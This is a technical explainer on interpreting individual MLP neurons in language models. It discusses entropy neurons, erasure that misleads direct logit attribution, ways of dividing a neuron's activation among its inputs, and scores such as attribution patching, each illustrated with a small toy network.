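A neuron can change the prediction a lot while its fixed-scale contribution is zero. For example, the toy network's residual stream could have a third entry whose unembedding weight is zero for every token. With the final vector (3.5, 2.5, 0), the scale is 2.48 and A minus B is 0.40. If another neuron writes (0, 0, 7.45), the scale doubles and A minus B falls to 0.20. Direct logit attribution then assigns that neuron a contribution of 0 and halves every other component's contribution.

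Halving all the logits keeps the tokens' ranking the same but makes the prediction less confident. For three tokens with logits 4, 2 and 0, it lowers the top token's probability from 87% to 67%.

Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) showed in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* that some last-layer neurons work this way. Earlier researchers had noticed that these neurons have long value vectors that hardly affect the logits, and had named them entropy neurons, after a measure of how spread out the model's predictions are. Stolfo and colleagues sorted the directions of GPT-2 Small's residual stream by how strongly the unembedding amplifies them. About a dozen of the 768 directions, the least amplified, have almost no effect on the logits, and the entropy neurons write almost entirely along those.

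They then replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured how much the model's loss changed, once with the scale fixed and once with it recomputed. For 100 random neurons, the two measurements were about the same. For six entropy neurons, the recomputed effect was much larger, and in some cases the fixed-scale effect was only a small fraction of it. (Stolfo and colleagues call the fixed-scale measurement the direct effect, while Baroni and colleagues use that name for the recomputed one.)

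One of the six, neuron 2378 in layer 11, seems to hedge against confident mistakes. When a passage repeats, GPT-2 Small becomes very confident about the next token, and the neuron's activation changes. Preventing the activation from exceeding its average on the first copy of the passage reduced the entropy of the model's predictions by up to 70%. The neuron therefore slightly increases the loss when a confident prediction is right and prevents a large loss when it is wrong.

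Stolfo and colleagues also describe token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. These neurons do affect the logits directly, but their effect cancels out in the logit difference between two equally common tokens.

Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in every model family they examined, the largest model being Llama 2 7B. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) also found them in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, with nearly the same ones in the base and post-trained versions of each model. However, it identified them by their weights, which doesn't test what they do. Llama 3.1 dates from 2024, so these results don't show whether the newest models have such neurons. Models may not need them much, since Baroni and colleagues report that the neurons are inactive in their versions of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, which predict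 text only slightly worse than the originals.

It's also unclear whether these neurons only rescale. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) ablated entropy neurons in several models and found that this made the models switch between facts in the prompt and facts from training more often than ablating random neurons did. Rescaling can't change which token ranks first, so if the models were answering with their top-ranked tokens, the neurons must have had some direct effect too.

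*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) suggests how that could happen. Xu took the 5% of directions that the unembedding amplifies least and replaced the final vector's component along them with its average. In ten models, including Llama 3.1 8B and two Qwen3 models, this moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predicted probabilities several times as much on average. The two most likely next tokens, such as "cup" and "glass" after a sentence about pouring milk, often differ along these directions even though most of the vocabulary doesn't.

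The result holds with the scale fixed, so the scale can't explain it. The effect varies a lot around the average. The change in probabilities exceeded that of random changes in only 47% to 68% of documents, depending on the model. Xu's 5% is also a wider band than the 1% to 2% of directions that Stolfo and colleagues used, so the result may not apply to entropy neurons. But the result weakens the inference that a small average effect on the logits means no direct effect on the choice between two close candidates.

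### Cancellation and erasure

In the toy network, neuron 1 contributes three times the final logit difference and neuron 2 contributes minus four times. Multiples like these are a sign that large contributions are cancelling, and in real models the cancellation is more extreme. *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) splits the predicted token's logit, relative to the average token's, into contributions from MLP neurons and single channels of attention heads. In the median model of the eighteen it tested, the contributions against the token added up to seven times the net total.

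This makes it hard to say how many neurons a prediction depends on. If components are ranked by absolute size, it takes between 3,000 and 200,000 of them to account for most of the contributions to one prediction. In the GPT-2-sized model that Oskin trained, 53 components account for 90% of the net contribution. But the opposing contributions in that model are about 20 times the net, so the supporting ones must be about 21 times the net, and the 53 components make up only about 4% of the supporting total. The count of 53 is meaningful only if the remaining components cancel and have no other role. Oskin has better evidence than this count. Keeping only eight components at a position and setting the others there to zero was enough to produce the same token, while keeping eight random components never produced it in 115 attempts.

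Some of this cancellation happens because later components respond to what earlier ones wrote. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) studied gelu-4l, a small four-layer model, and found an attention head in the first layer whose output later heads erase. Six of the eight heads in the third layer write in the opposite direction and together remove about 91% of it. When they removed the first-layer head's output from the input to those six heads, most of the erasure stopped.

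Direct logit attribution lists the head and its erasers as separate components with opposite contributions. Suppose the head contributes 3 to a logit difference and the erasers contribute −2.7 by removing what it wrote. The sum, 0.3, is right, but someone who read only the head's contribution would expect removing the head to lower the difference by 3. The difference would fall by only 0.3, because the erasers would have nothing left to erase.

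Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, separates the two routes in a formula that leaves out the normalisation. Let $t$ be a component's output, $W_U$ the unembedding matrix and $R(t)$ the rest of the final vector, which depends on $t$ because later layers respond to it. The logits are $W_U(t + R(t))$, so replacing $t$ with a baseline $t^0$ lowers them by

$$W_U\,(t - t^0) \;+\; W_U\,\big(R(t) - R(t^0)\big).$$

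The first part is the direct effect, the second is the indirect effect, and their sum is the total effect. Direct logit attribution measures only the direct effect. With erasure, the indirect effect nearly cancels the direct effect. A neuron in the last layer has no later layers to respond to it, so only the normalisation can make direct logit attribution misleading there.

Janiak and colleagues also built prompts to show how misleading direct logit attribution can be. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the method suggests that the first-layer head raises the logit for "bottom" relative to "top". But when they gave the head unrelated text as input, its contribution stayed about the same, so the head wasn't using the sentence about the cupboard. In the same test, four other heads with large contributions lost most of them. A mean baseline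 would probably have revealed the problem too.

An eraser's contribution looks like evidence against "bottom", so a researcher might make the same mistake and label it as a component that suppresses the word, when it only removes something an earlier component wrote. In models that use one matrix for both embedding and unembedding, such as GPT-2, the current token's embedding usually adds to that same token's logit. Some of what later components write may cancel this bias towards repeating the current token.

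This study covers one attention head in one very small model, so it doesn't show how often MLP neurons write or erase in this way. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers and checking the results by activation patching, which means copying a component's activation from one run into another to see how the output changes. Patching measures the total effect, including any compensation by later layers.

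### The neuron for " an"

The LessWrong post *we found an neuron in gpt 2* describes a neuron that looks important by several of these measures. The post examines how GPT-2 Large chooses between " a" and " an" (the space is part of the token), a choice that depends on a word the model hasn't produced yet. The prompt has a sentence about picking a pear from a pear tree, followed by "I climbed up the apple tree and picked". The model gives " an" a probability of 64%. Changing "apple" to "lemon" makes it predict " a".

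The researchers read the logit difference between " an" and " a" off the residual stream after each layer and saw it jump after the MLP in layer 31. They then ran the lemon prompt while restoring activations from the apple prompt. Restoring neuron 892 of that MLP recovered 50% of the logit difference between the two prompts, and restoring the whole MLP recovered 49%.

The layer's other 5,119 neurons have a combined effect close to zero here. Some of them could still have large effects that cancel, as neurons 1 and 2 of the toy network partly do, so the measurement doesn't establish the claim, made by one of the researchers in the comments, that the rest of the layer is "entirely unhelpful". Patching also lets the last four layers respond, so the 50% is the neuron's total effect and not its direct contribution.

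Separate evidence from the value vector suggests that the neuron promotes " an" directly. The vector's dot product with the embedding of " an", which the post calls congruence, is far higher than with ordinary tokens, and no other neuron has as high a congruence with " an". Most of the other tokens with high congruence are variants such as " An" and "An". The logit difference alone couldn't show that the promotion is direct, because the neuron could have produced the same difference by suppressing " a", or by writing something that a later layer turned into a preference for " an".

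One prompt can't show that a neuron does this in general, so the researchers also ran the model on about 10 million tokens of varied text. The higher the neuron's activation, the more often " an" was the top prediction, and at the highest activations it always was. But the model made " an" its top prediction only 1,500 times, although the token occurred 12,000 times. The neuron may help explain the confident cases but not how the model handles the rest.

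The search for similar neurons worked less well at first. A neuron in layer 28 with a high dot product for " though" also promoted " however", and its activation was a poor indicator of whether " though" was the model's top prediction. The researchers then looked for neuron-token pairs in which each had its highest dot product with the other. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation correlated strongly with predictions of its token.

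A reader asked why the post ranked neurons by dot product instead of cosine similarity, which divides out the vectors' lengths. The reader argued that a value vector's length is partly arbitrary, because one could shorten the vector and lengthen the input weights to compensate. One of the researchers replied that length matters because if two value vectors point the same way and one is 100 times as long, the longer one has 100 times the effect on the logit.

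Both are right, because neither measure includes the activation. Neuron 1 of the toy network has the value vector (3, 0) and an activation of 1, while the rescaled version from earlier has (0.75, 0) and an activation of 4. Both versions add (3, 0) to the output, but the dot product of the value vector with the A minus B direction is 3 for the first and 0.75 for the second. Cosine similarity avoids that problem because it is 0.71 for both, but it would also be 0.71 for a neuron with the value vector (0.75, 0) and an activation of 1, which contributes only a quarter as much.

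A later commenter pointed out that the reader's argument is weaker for GPT-2 than for a ReLU model, because GPT-2 uses GELU and the rescaling isn't exact. Dot products are therefore somewhat more comparable, but another commenter noted that a neuron with a smaller dot product can still contribute more if its activation is higher. When text is available, it's better to compare neurons by activation times dot product, which is each neuron's contribution apart from the final scale and gains. When only the weights are available, either ranking is a reasonable way to find candidates. For this question, it would be better to take the dot product with " an" minus " a".

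None of this explains why the neuron is active after "apple" and not after "lemon". The researchers looked briefly at how well the residual stream matched the neuron's input weights at each depth. The match began to increase around layer 16, and no single layer stood out as its source.

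## Tracing a neuron's activation back to its causes

To explain why the " an" neuron is active after "apple" but not after "lemon", a researcher has to work backwards from its activation to the components that wrote to the residual stream before it. Like the MLP's output, the neuron's pre-activation is an exact sum, with one term for each earlier component. But the activation is a nonlinear function of the pre-activation, so there is no unique way to divide it among those components. Researchers have proposed several rules for dividing it, and these rules give different answers even for a neuron with two inputs.

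### The pre-activation is a sum

A neuron takes the dot product of its input weights with the normalised residual stream. Since the residual stream is a sum, the dot product splits into one piece per component. Let $t_s$ be the vector that component $s$ added, $\rho$ the divisor that the normalisation used on this run, and $w$ and $b$ the neuron's input weights and input bias after folding. Then

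$$z = \sum_s \frac{w \cdot t_s}{\rho} + b.$$

As with direct logit attribution, the sum is exact only for the recorded divisor. With LayerNorm, each $t_s$ has to be centred first. If the component is an earlier neuron with activation $a_s$ and value vector $v_s$, it contributes $a_s\,(w \cdot v_s)/\rho$. The dot product $w \cdot v_s$ depends only on the weights, so a researcher can compute it once for each pair of neurons. If it is positive, a positive activation in the earlier neuron raises the later neuron's pre-activation.

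Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), explain why a fixed factor like this is useful. Suppose that on one input, a feature for Polish surnames is an important cause of a later feature. That doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. The direct contribution of one transcoder feature to another, like that of one neuron to another, is an activation times a fixed dot product, so the dot product gives some information about untested inputs. An influence that passes through another MLP has no such fixed factor, because it also depends on the slopes of that MLP's nonlinearities, which change with the input.

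In the toy network, suppose that an earlier component P wrote (2, 0) and another component Q wrote (0, 1). Neuron 2 has input weights (1, 1) and an input bias of −1. Ignoring the normalisation, its pre-activation splits unambiguously into 2 from P, 1 from Q and −1 from the bias, for a total of 2.

### Dividing neuron 2's activation

ReLU leaves the pre-activation of 2 unchanged, so neuron 2's activation is also 2. Here is how several rules divide it:

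| Rule | P | Q | Input bias | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Removing one input at a time | 2 | 1 | no share | 3 |
| Integrated gradients from a zero input | 1.33 | 0.67 | no share | 2 |
| Shapley values | 1.5 | 0.5 | no share | 2 |

**Gradient times input** multiplies each contribution by the slope of the nonlinearity at the current pre-activation. Here the slope is 1, so each share equals its term in the pre-activation. This amounts to treating the nonlinearity as a straight line with that slope all the way down to zero. For ReLU, the shares add up to the activation as long as the bias gets a share too. For curved functions, they generally don't. The slope of SiLU at 2 is 1.09, so the shares add up to 2.18, while the activation is 1.76.

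**Removing one input at a time** gives the actual effect of each removal. Without P, the pre-activation and activation are both 0, so the activation drops by 2. Without Q, both are 1, so the activation drops by 1. These drops add up to 3, but removing both inputs lowers the activation by only 2, from 2 to 0.

The extra 1 comes from an interaction between P and Q. P alone would give an activation of 1, because the bias subtracts 1 from its 2, and Q alone would give 0. Together they give 2, which is 1 more than the sum of their separate activations, because the bias subtracts 1 only once. Removing either input eliminates this extra 1, so the removal method counts it twice. Adding each input alone to an empty residual stream gives 1 and 0, which leaves the interaction out.

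**Integrated gradients**, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, fades all the inputs in together from a baseline and adds up the effects along the way. For a function $F$, an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the share of input $i$ is

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha.$$

When P and Q are both at a fraction $\alpha$ of their full strength, neuron 2's pre-activation is $3\alpha - 1$. The neuron is inactive for the first third of the path and has a slope of 1 for the rest, so each input is credited with two thirds of its contribution to the pre-activation. P gets 1.33 and Q gets 0.67, which assigns a third of the interaction to P and two thirds to Q.

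For a single ungated neuron, the integral has a simple solution. If the pre-activation goes from $z^0$ to $z$ along the path, each input's share is the change it made to the pre-activation times the average slope,

$$\frac{f(z) - f(z^0)}{z - z^0},$$

which here is (2 − 0) / (2 − (−1)), or 2/3. Larger parts of a network need a numerical estimate. With ten equally spaced steps, as Arora and colleagues use in their experiments, neuron 2 would be active on seven of the ten. The estimated shares would be 1.4 and 0.7, which add up to slightly too much.

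**Shapley values**, from a 1953 paper on game theory by Lloyd Shapley, average each input's effect on the activation over all the orders in which the inputs could arrive. If P comes first, it raises the activation from 0 to 1, and then Q raises it from 1 to 2. If Q comes first, it adds nothing, and then P adds 2. The averages are 1.5 for P and 0.5 for Q, which splits the interaction equally. Computing Shapley values exactly means considering every subset of the inputs. This is impossible for the thousands of components that feed a real neuron, so researchers have to sample.

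Integrated gradients and Shapley values both give shares that add up to the change from the baseline, a property called completeness. Many different divisions satisfy completeness because it constrains only the total. The shares also don't predict the effect of removing an input. For example, P's Shapley value is 1.5, but removing P lowers the activation to 0, not to 0.5.

### The bias and the starting point

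The table gives the bias a share under only one of the rules, which explains much of the disagreement. The integrated gradients and Shapley values above treat the bias as a fixed part of the neuron. One could instead treat it as a third input that starts at zero. Integrated gradients would then give 2, 1 and −1, the same as gradient times input, and Shapley values would be 1.83, 0.83 and −0.67. So integrated gradients can give P either 1.33 or 2, depending on how the researcher treats the bias.

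Keeping the bias in place seems more natural if the question is what made the neuron active on this input, since the threshold is the same on every input. But when the bias is positive, it can activate the neuron by itself. A neuron with an input bias of 2 has an activation of 2 even when the input is zero. That part of the activation can't be attributed to any of the inputs, so it needs a separate line, as the output bias does.

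The baseline matters as much here as it did for measuring a neuron's contribution to the output. The toy network never receives a zero input if LayerNorm comes before it, so a contrasting input may be a better baseline. Compared with the network's other possible input, (−1, 4), the first entry is 3 higher and the second is 3 lower. Integrated gradients gives them shares of 3 and −3, which cancel because neuron 2's activation is 2 on both inputs. The Shapley values are 2.5 and −2.5. The two methods differ because one of the orders used to compute Shapley values passes through the mixed input (−1, 1), where neuron 2 is inactive, while the straight path between the two real inputs stays in the active region. A Shapley value can therefore depend on input combinations that the network would never receive.

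Inactive neurons show most clearly why a contrasting input can help. On the input (2, 1), neuron 3 has a pre-activation of −1 and a slope of zero, so gradient times input gives every input a share of 0. On (−1, 4), the same neuron has an activation of 2. It switched off because the second entry fell from 4 to 1, and integrated gradients from (−1, 4) gives that entry a share of −2. Gradient times input may be similarly uninformative for a researcher who asks why the " an" neuron is *not* active after "lemon", though GELU's slope is rarely exactly zero.

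### Two rules from 2023

Many earlier methods for tracing the influence of input tokens through a transformer left out the MLPs, stopping at their nonlinearity. In 2023, two groups of researchers found ways to include the MLPs.

Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, wanted to split a text classifier's prediction among the words of its input. Their method keeps a separate vector for each input token and carries all of these vectors through the network. At each neuron, it replaces the nonlinearity with a straight line through the origin and the point that the neuron actually reached. The slope of this line is

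$$\theta = \frac{f(z)}{z},$$

and each token's share of the activation is $\theta$ times its contribution to $z$. The shares add up exactly, because the line gives the right value at $z$. For neuron 2, $\theta$ is 1. For a SiLU neuron with a pre-activation of 2, it is 0.88.

The rule assumes that the nonlinearity passes through the origin and is monotonic. GELU isn't monotonic below zero, but Modarressi and colleagues ignore this because the values there are small. Non-monotonicity can still reverse a conclusion about a single neuron. At a pre-activation of −3, SiLU gives −0.14, so $\theta$ is +0.05, but the actual slope is −0.09. An input that pushes the pre-activation up slightly therefore lowers the activation, though the rule gives that input a positive share.

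*DecompX* describes two ways to handle the biases. The first leaves them out, which for neuron 2 gives P a share of 2 and Q a share of 1, for a total of 3. The second, AbsDot, divides each layer's bias vector among the inputs in proportion to the absolute value of its dot product with each input's contribution. In the toy network, the input biases form the vector (−1, −1, −2). P contributes (2, 2, 0) to the three pre-activations and Q contributes (0, 1, 1), so the absolute dot products are 4 and 3. P therefore gets 4/7 of the bias and Q gets 3/7, which makes their shares of neuron 2's activation 1.43 and 0.57.

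These shares add up to 2, but they depend on neurons unrelated to neuron 2. If neuron 3's input bias were 0 instead of −2, the dot products would be 4 and 1, and neuron 2's shares would change to 1.2 and 0.8. Modarressi and colleagues present AbsDot as a workable choice supported by preliminary results, and say other techniques are possible. For a question about one neuron, it's clearer to report the bias separately.

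*Analyzing Feed-Forward Blocks in Transformers through the Lens of Attention Maps* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2023) uses integrated gradients instead. It applies the method only to the nonlinearity, since the rest of the MLP is linear, with a baseline of zero. It treats the bias as another input with its own share. The paper describes the line in *DecompX* as a coarse approximation and its own division as exact.

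At this step, however, the two methods give the same shares. When the bias counts as an input, the path starts at a pre-activation of zero, and the average slope from there to $z$ is $f(z)/z$, which is $\theta$. For neuron 2, both methods give 2 and 1 to the inputs and −1 to the bias, before AbsDot redistributes the bias's share. Both divisions add up exactly, but other divisions would too.

Kobayashi and colleagues used the method to study how MLPs change the mix of tokens behind each vector. An MLP can't move information between positions, but it can amplify one token's contribution to a vector relative to another's. In one GPT-2 example, the layer 3 MLP strengthened the contribution of "rather" to the vector at "than". Across BERT and GPT-2, the most amplified pairs often formed words or set phrases. The residual connection and the next normalisation then undid much of the change, so a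 large shift inside the MLP may have little effect on what later layers receive. These findings depend on the rule used to divide the activations, and Kobayashi and colleagues left a comparison with the *DecompX* approach to future work.

### Gated neurons and the half rule

A gated neuron's activation is harder to trace because it is the product of two numbers that both depend on the input. The gated neuron from earlier has a gate pre-activation of 2 and a linear branch of −3, so its activation is 1.76 × −3, or −5.28. Suppose P supplies the whole gate pre-activation and Q supplies the whole linear branch. Removing either one makes the activation zero, a change of 5.28, so the two changes add up to twice the size of the activation they are meant to explain.

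Gradient times input has the same problem. If we replace SiLU with the line from *DecompX*, with a slope of 0.88, P's share is 2 × 0.88 × −3, or −5.28, and Q's share is 1.76 × −3, also −5.28. Together they are exactly twice the activation. This happens with any product of two linear functions, since doubling the input multiplies the product by four. (With SiLU's actual slope, P's share would be −6.54 and the total would be more than twice the activation.)

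The half rule corrects this by halving the gradient wherever two input-dependent quantities multiply, so P and Q each get −2.64. Arora and colleagues took the rule from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older family of methods for passing scores backwards through a network. They use it in RelP, the scoring method they used to find their small sets of neurons. RelP holds SiLU's sigmoid factor fixed. Since $\text{SiLU}(z)/z$ is the sigmoid of $z$, this is the same line as in *DecompX*. They point out that the shares add up only if RelP applies the half rule to gated MLPs.

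Components usually contribute to both branches. If P contributes $g_P$ to one factor and $u_P$ to the other, and Q contributes $g_Q$ and $u_Q$, the half rule gives P

$$g_P u_P + \tfrac{1}{2}\left(g_P u_Q + g_Q u_P\right).$$

P gets all of the product it could have made alone and half of each product that needed both components. Integrated gradients from zero and Shapley values divide a plain product the same way, which is a good argument for the rule, but the rule is still a convention. The real neuron isn't a plain product because SiLU is curved, and integrated gradients on the actual function gives P −2.94 and Q −2.34. A non-zero baseline would also change the division. For example, if Q's contribution was the same on a contrasting input and only P's changed, all of the change in the activation would be attributed to P.

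### Layer-wise Target Propagation

The March 2026 paper *Layer-wise Target Propagation* builds these rules into a method for tracing a whole prediction. Instead of carrying every component forward, Jantsch and colleagues carry one vector backwards. This vector, the target, is the direction in the residual stream that raises the chosen token's logit once the later layers have responded. The procedure is:

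1. Run the model once and store the activations. Start with the chosen token's row of the unembedding matrix as the target $t$.
2. At each gated neuron, take the dot product $\lambda = v \cdot t$, which measures how much the neuron's value vector matters for the target.
3. Send $\lambda$ back through the linear branch while holding the gate fixed, which gives $\text{SiLU}(s)\,\lambda\, w^{\text{lin}}$, where $s$ is the gate's pre-activation.
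4. Send it back through the gate while holding the linear branch's output $u$ fixed, using the line through the origin. This gives $\frac{\text{SiLU}(s)}{s}\, u\, \lambda\, w^{\text{gate}}$.
5. Weight the two vectors by a half each, divide by the normalisation scale and apply the gains, and add the result to $t$. Treat the attention block in a similar way, then continue to the layer below.

A component's score is the dot product of the vector it wrote with the target at that depth. (The formula for the gate in the paper's main text omits the factor $u$, but the derivation in its appendix includes it.)

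This is called the half rule because its weights are one half, but they can be changed. Jantsch and colleagues tried shifting weight between the parts that carry content (the linear branches and attention values) and those that control it (the gates and attention queries and keys). Scores for input tokens were most accurate with 50% to 70% of the weight on content, but scores for individual components were best with about 20%. They chose equal weights as a compromise. If an equal split were the true way to divide a product, one would expect it to work best for both purposes.

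The main advantage is speed, since one backward pass scores every component. On a reading comprehension dataset, the method took 129 seconds with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, while activation patching took about an hour and a half. Jantsch and colleagues also tested the scores by setting components to zero. On factual statements, keeping only the highest-scoring attention heads and neurons preserved the answer better than the other rankings they tried. On a task where the model identifies a sentence's indirect object, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations did slightly better on their combined measure (92.9 against 86.9).

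They also compared the scores with exact activation patching on 200 examples of the indirect object task. The correlation was 0.80, and 14 of the top 20 components were the same. But this comparison covered only attention heads, so it doesn't test how well the half rule divides a gated neuron's activation.

The scores don't quite add up to the original total, either. The MLP step preserves the total, but the treatment of attention's softmax loses about 2.3% of it in each layer. At the input embeddings, the mismatch was 0.73 on a normalised scale, compared with 1.01 for gradient times input. If the scale is relative to the logit, which would fit a loss of 2.3% in each of 32 layers, the tokens' shares add up to only about a quarter of the logit. More fundamentally, the paper acknowledges that the method discards the terms for interactions between components, so it may be least accurate for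 components that interact strongly, like P and Q in the gated example.

### Direct and indirect causes

A neuron can influence a later one directly or through neurons in between. The total effect includes every route, so a diagram of total effects can count the same influence more than once. For example, if neuron 1 acts on neuron 3 only through neuron 2, the diagram has an arrow from 1 to 3 as well as arrows from 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3.

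Arora and colleagues compared the two approaches on their subject-verb agreement sentences. They scored the connections between the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons and tested how much of the logit difference remained when they kept only the strongest connections. Direct connections, computed by blocking the routes through intermediate MLPs, preserved more of it than total effects or a version of integrated gradients. About 100,000 direct connections preserved more than 80% of the logit difference, measured from the value with everything ablated. Direct connections therefore seem to work better in a diagram of causes, but 100,000 are far too many for a person to read.

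### How many inputs a neuron needs

The rule for dividing the activation matters less if only a few components affect the neuron. In July 2026, Knittel and Pfister tested how many earlier components are enough to reproduce a neuron's pre-activation, using four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model with gated MLPs.

The components are the individual neurons of earlier layers and the individual attention dimensions. An attention dimension is one entry of the vector that attention's output matrix multiplies, so like a neuron it has a number that varies and a fixed vector that it writes. If $c_s$ is the number and $u_s$ the vector, the component's relevance for a neuron with input weights $w$ is the variance of its contribution to the pre-activation:

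$$R_s = \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{c_s}{\rho}\, w \cdot u_s\right) = (w \cdot u_s)^2\, \text{Var}\!\left(\frac{c_s}{\rho}\right).$$

A component scores highly if its vector lines up with the neuron's input weights and its activation varies a lot. A component that always contributes the same amount scores zero, however large that amount, because it acts as a bias. The variance on the right is the same for every target neuron, so scoring all pairs takes little more than computing the dot products.

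For each neuron, Knittel and Pfister kept the embeddings and the highest-scoring components, and replaced every other component's activation with its average. They left the normalisation divisor at its original value. Then they compared the resulting pre-activations with the real ones on text they hadn't used to compute the scores.

With 10% of the components, the two correlated strongly in all the models. With 5%, the masked pre-activation still predicted well whether the neuron was active, defined as having an activation above 0.5. AUROC, the probability that a random token on which the neuron is active ranks above a random token on which it isn't, exceeded 0.9 in most layers. Guessing would give 0.5. Choosing components at random gave only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers, even with 25% of them. In the first layer, 1% was nearly enough, because the embeddings, which the test always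 keeps, largely determine the pre-activation there.

About 43,000 neurons and attention dimensions come before the last MLP of GPT-2 Small, so even 5% of them is over 2,000. Many of these are inactive on any one input. If a tenth of the earlier neurons are relevant and a twentieth are active at a time, only about 170 neurons are both. To check this, Knittel and Pfister also set all but the most active 15% or 5% of neurons in each earlier layer to a typical inactive value, and the results for the middle layers barely changed.

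An AUROC of 0.9 also allows many errors if the neuron is rarely active. With that AUROC, for example, a cutoff might catch 82% of the tokens on which the neuron is active and wrongly include 18% of the rest. If the neuron is active on 1% of tokens, about 96% of the tokens above that cutoff would be mistakes. Neither measure would detect a masked pre-activation that was always too high by the same amount, though such an error could change the activation considerably.

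A stricter test applied the masks to every MLP neuron in every layer at once, so that errors could build up through the network. Setting the selected quarter of each neuron's inputs to average values barely changed perplexity, whereas masking a random quarter did noticeable damage. Performance got worse as Knittel and Pfister masked more inputs, and choosing inputs separately for each neuron eventually became no better than keeping the same high-variance components for all of them. That happened with between 10% and 5% of inputs kept for the two smaller GPT-2 models, around 15% for the two larger ones, and between 25% and 15% for Qwen2.5-0.5B. The Qwen test was harder because it masked the inputs to both branches of each gated neuron, while the tests of individual Qwen neurons had covered only the gate.

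The pre-activation is a sum by definition once the divisor is fixed, and the tests of individual neurons show that a modest share of its terms account for most of its variation. These results aren't evidence that activations are additive, and they don't show how to divide an activation among those terms. If the mask keeps both P and Q, it keeps their whole interaction, so the result is the same however one splits that interaction between them. The test on the whole model does pass through the nonlinearities, but it measures whether the kept inputs are enough to predict text, not what each one contributed.

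The relevance score also treats components one at a time. If a hundred components each contribute with a standard deviation of 0.1 and always rise and fall together, their sum could have a standard deviation of 10, yet each would rank below a single component with a standard deviation of 1. Rare causes can rank low too. A neuron that is active on one token in 10,000, with an activation of 10, has a standard deviation of only 0.1, but it could be the whole reason a later neuron is active on a particular prompt. Scores that depend on the input might find such causes, and Knittel and Pfister suggest these scores might also reduce the number of inputs needed.

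The largest model tested has 1.5 billion parameters, so it isn't clear whether neurons in much larger models depend on a similar share of their inputs. The method can also identify an attention dimension that raises a neuron's pre-activation, but not the earlier token that the information came from. For the " an" neuron, that token is probably "apple", several tokens earlier, and tracing the activation back to it would require splitting the output of attention as well.

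## Scoring neurons for a behaviour

A large language model has hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, and a researcher has time to trace the causes and effects of only a few. The most direct way to choose them is to patch each neuron and measure how much the logit difference changes, but this takes a forward pass for every neuron at every token position. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion such passes for Chinchilla 70B on a prompt of 1,024 tokens. Researchers therefore usually rank the neurons by a score that takes less compute and patch only the highest-scoring ones.

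### Five scores

Let $m$ be the quantity to explain, such as A minus B, and $u$ the direction in the final vector that it measures, with the gains folded in. As before, $\rho$ is the final scale and $a_i^0$ the baseline activation. Researchers usually rank neurons by the absolute value of one of these scores:

| Score | Formula | Cost for all neurons | Neurons it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size of the term | $\lVert a_i v_i \rVert$ | one forward pass | those with short terms in the decisive direction |
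| Direct logit contribution | $a_i\, v_i \cdot u / \rho$ | one forward pass | those that act through later layers |
| Activation times gradient | $(a_i - a_i^0)\, \partial m / \partial a_i$ | one or two forward passes, one backward | those behind a saturated nonlinearity, or whose effects nearly cancel |
| Integrated gradients over activations | the same, with the gradient averaged along a path | about ten backward passes | those whose effect falls between the sampled points |
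| RelP | the same, with the gradient of a linearised model | one or two forward passes, one backward | those that change attention weights or the normalisation scale |

The first two scores rank the neurons differently even in the toy network. On the input (2, 1), neuron 1's term (3, 0) has length 3 and neuron 2's term (−2, 2) has length 2.83, so size ranks neuron 1 first. Their contributions to A minus B are +3 and −4, so the logit score ranks neuron 2 first. The rankings differ because all of neuron 2's term lies along the A minus B direction, but only part of neuron 1's does. A term of (10, 10) would be longer than both but contribute nothing to A minus B.

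The direct logit contribution is zero for every neuron at a token position before the last, because the last position's final vector doesn't contain those neurons' terms. In "The secretaries near the cars", a neuron at "secretaries" may detect the plural, and attention may then carry that information to "cars", where the model predicts the verb. The neuron at "secretaries" would score zero even if the model couldn't choose the right verb without it.

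The gradient $\partial m / \partial a_i$ measures how fast $m$ changes with the activation $a_i$, including effects through later layers. One backward pass computes it for every neuron. For a neuron in the last layer, with the scale held fixed, the gradient is $v_i \cdot u / \rho$, so with a zero baseline the score equals the direct logit contribution. When the baseline comes from a contrasting input, researchers call the method attribution patching.

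### Saturation and cancellation

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but patching often makes a large one. Kramár and colleagues identified two ways this makes attribution patching overlook important components.

Suppose that two earlier neurons, S and T, helped to produce the toy MLP's input (2, 1). S wrote (0, −2) and T wrote (1.5, 1). Ignoring the normalisation, their scores for A minus B at the end of the model are:

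| | S | T |
|---|---|---|
| Direct logit contribution | 2 | 0.5 |
| Activation times gradient | 6 | 0 |
| RelP | 6 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients, ten steps | 10 | −0.35 |
| True effect (with the neuron, minus without it) | 11 | −0.5 |

S shows the problem of saturation. Without S, the MLP's input would be (2, 3), and neuron 3 would be active and lower A minus B by 5. Part of S's effect is to keep neuron 3 off, but the gradient score leaves this out because the neuron's slope is zero when it is inactive.

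The gradient estimate of T's total effect is exactly 0, because T adds 0.5 directly and 4.5 through neuron 1, and subtracts 5 through neuron 2. But neurons 1 and 2 switch off partway through T's removal, so their true shares are 3 and −4, and the true total is −0.5. The two neuron estimates have the right sign and roughly the right size, but the contributions mostly cancel, leaving a total smaller than the error in either estimate.

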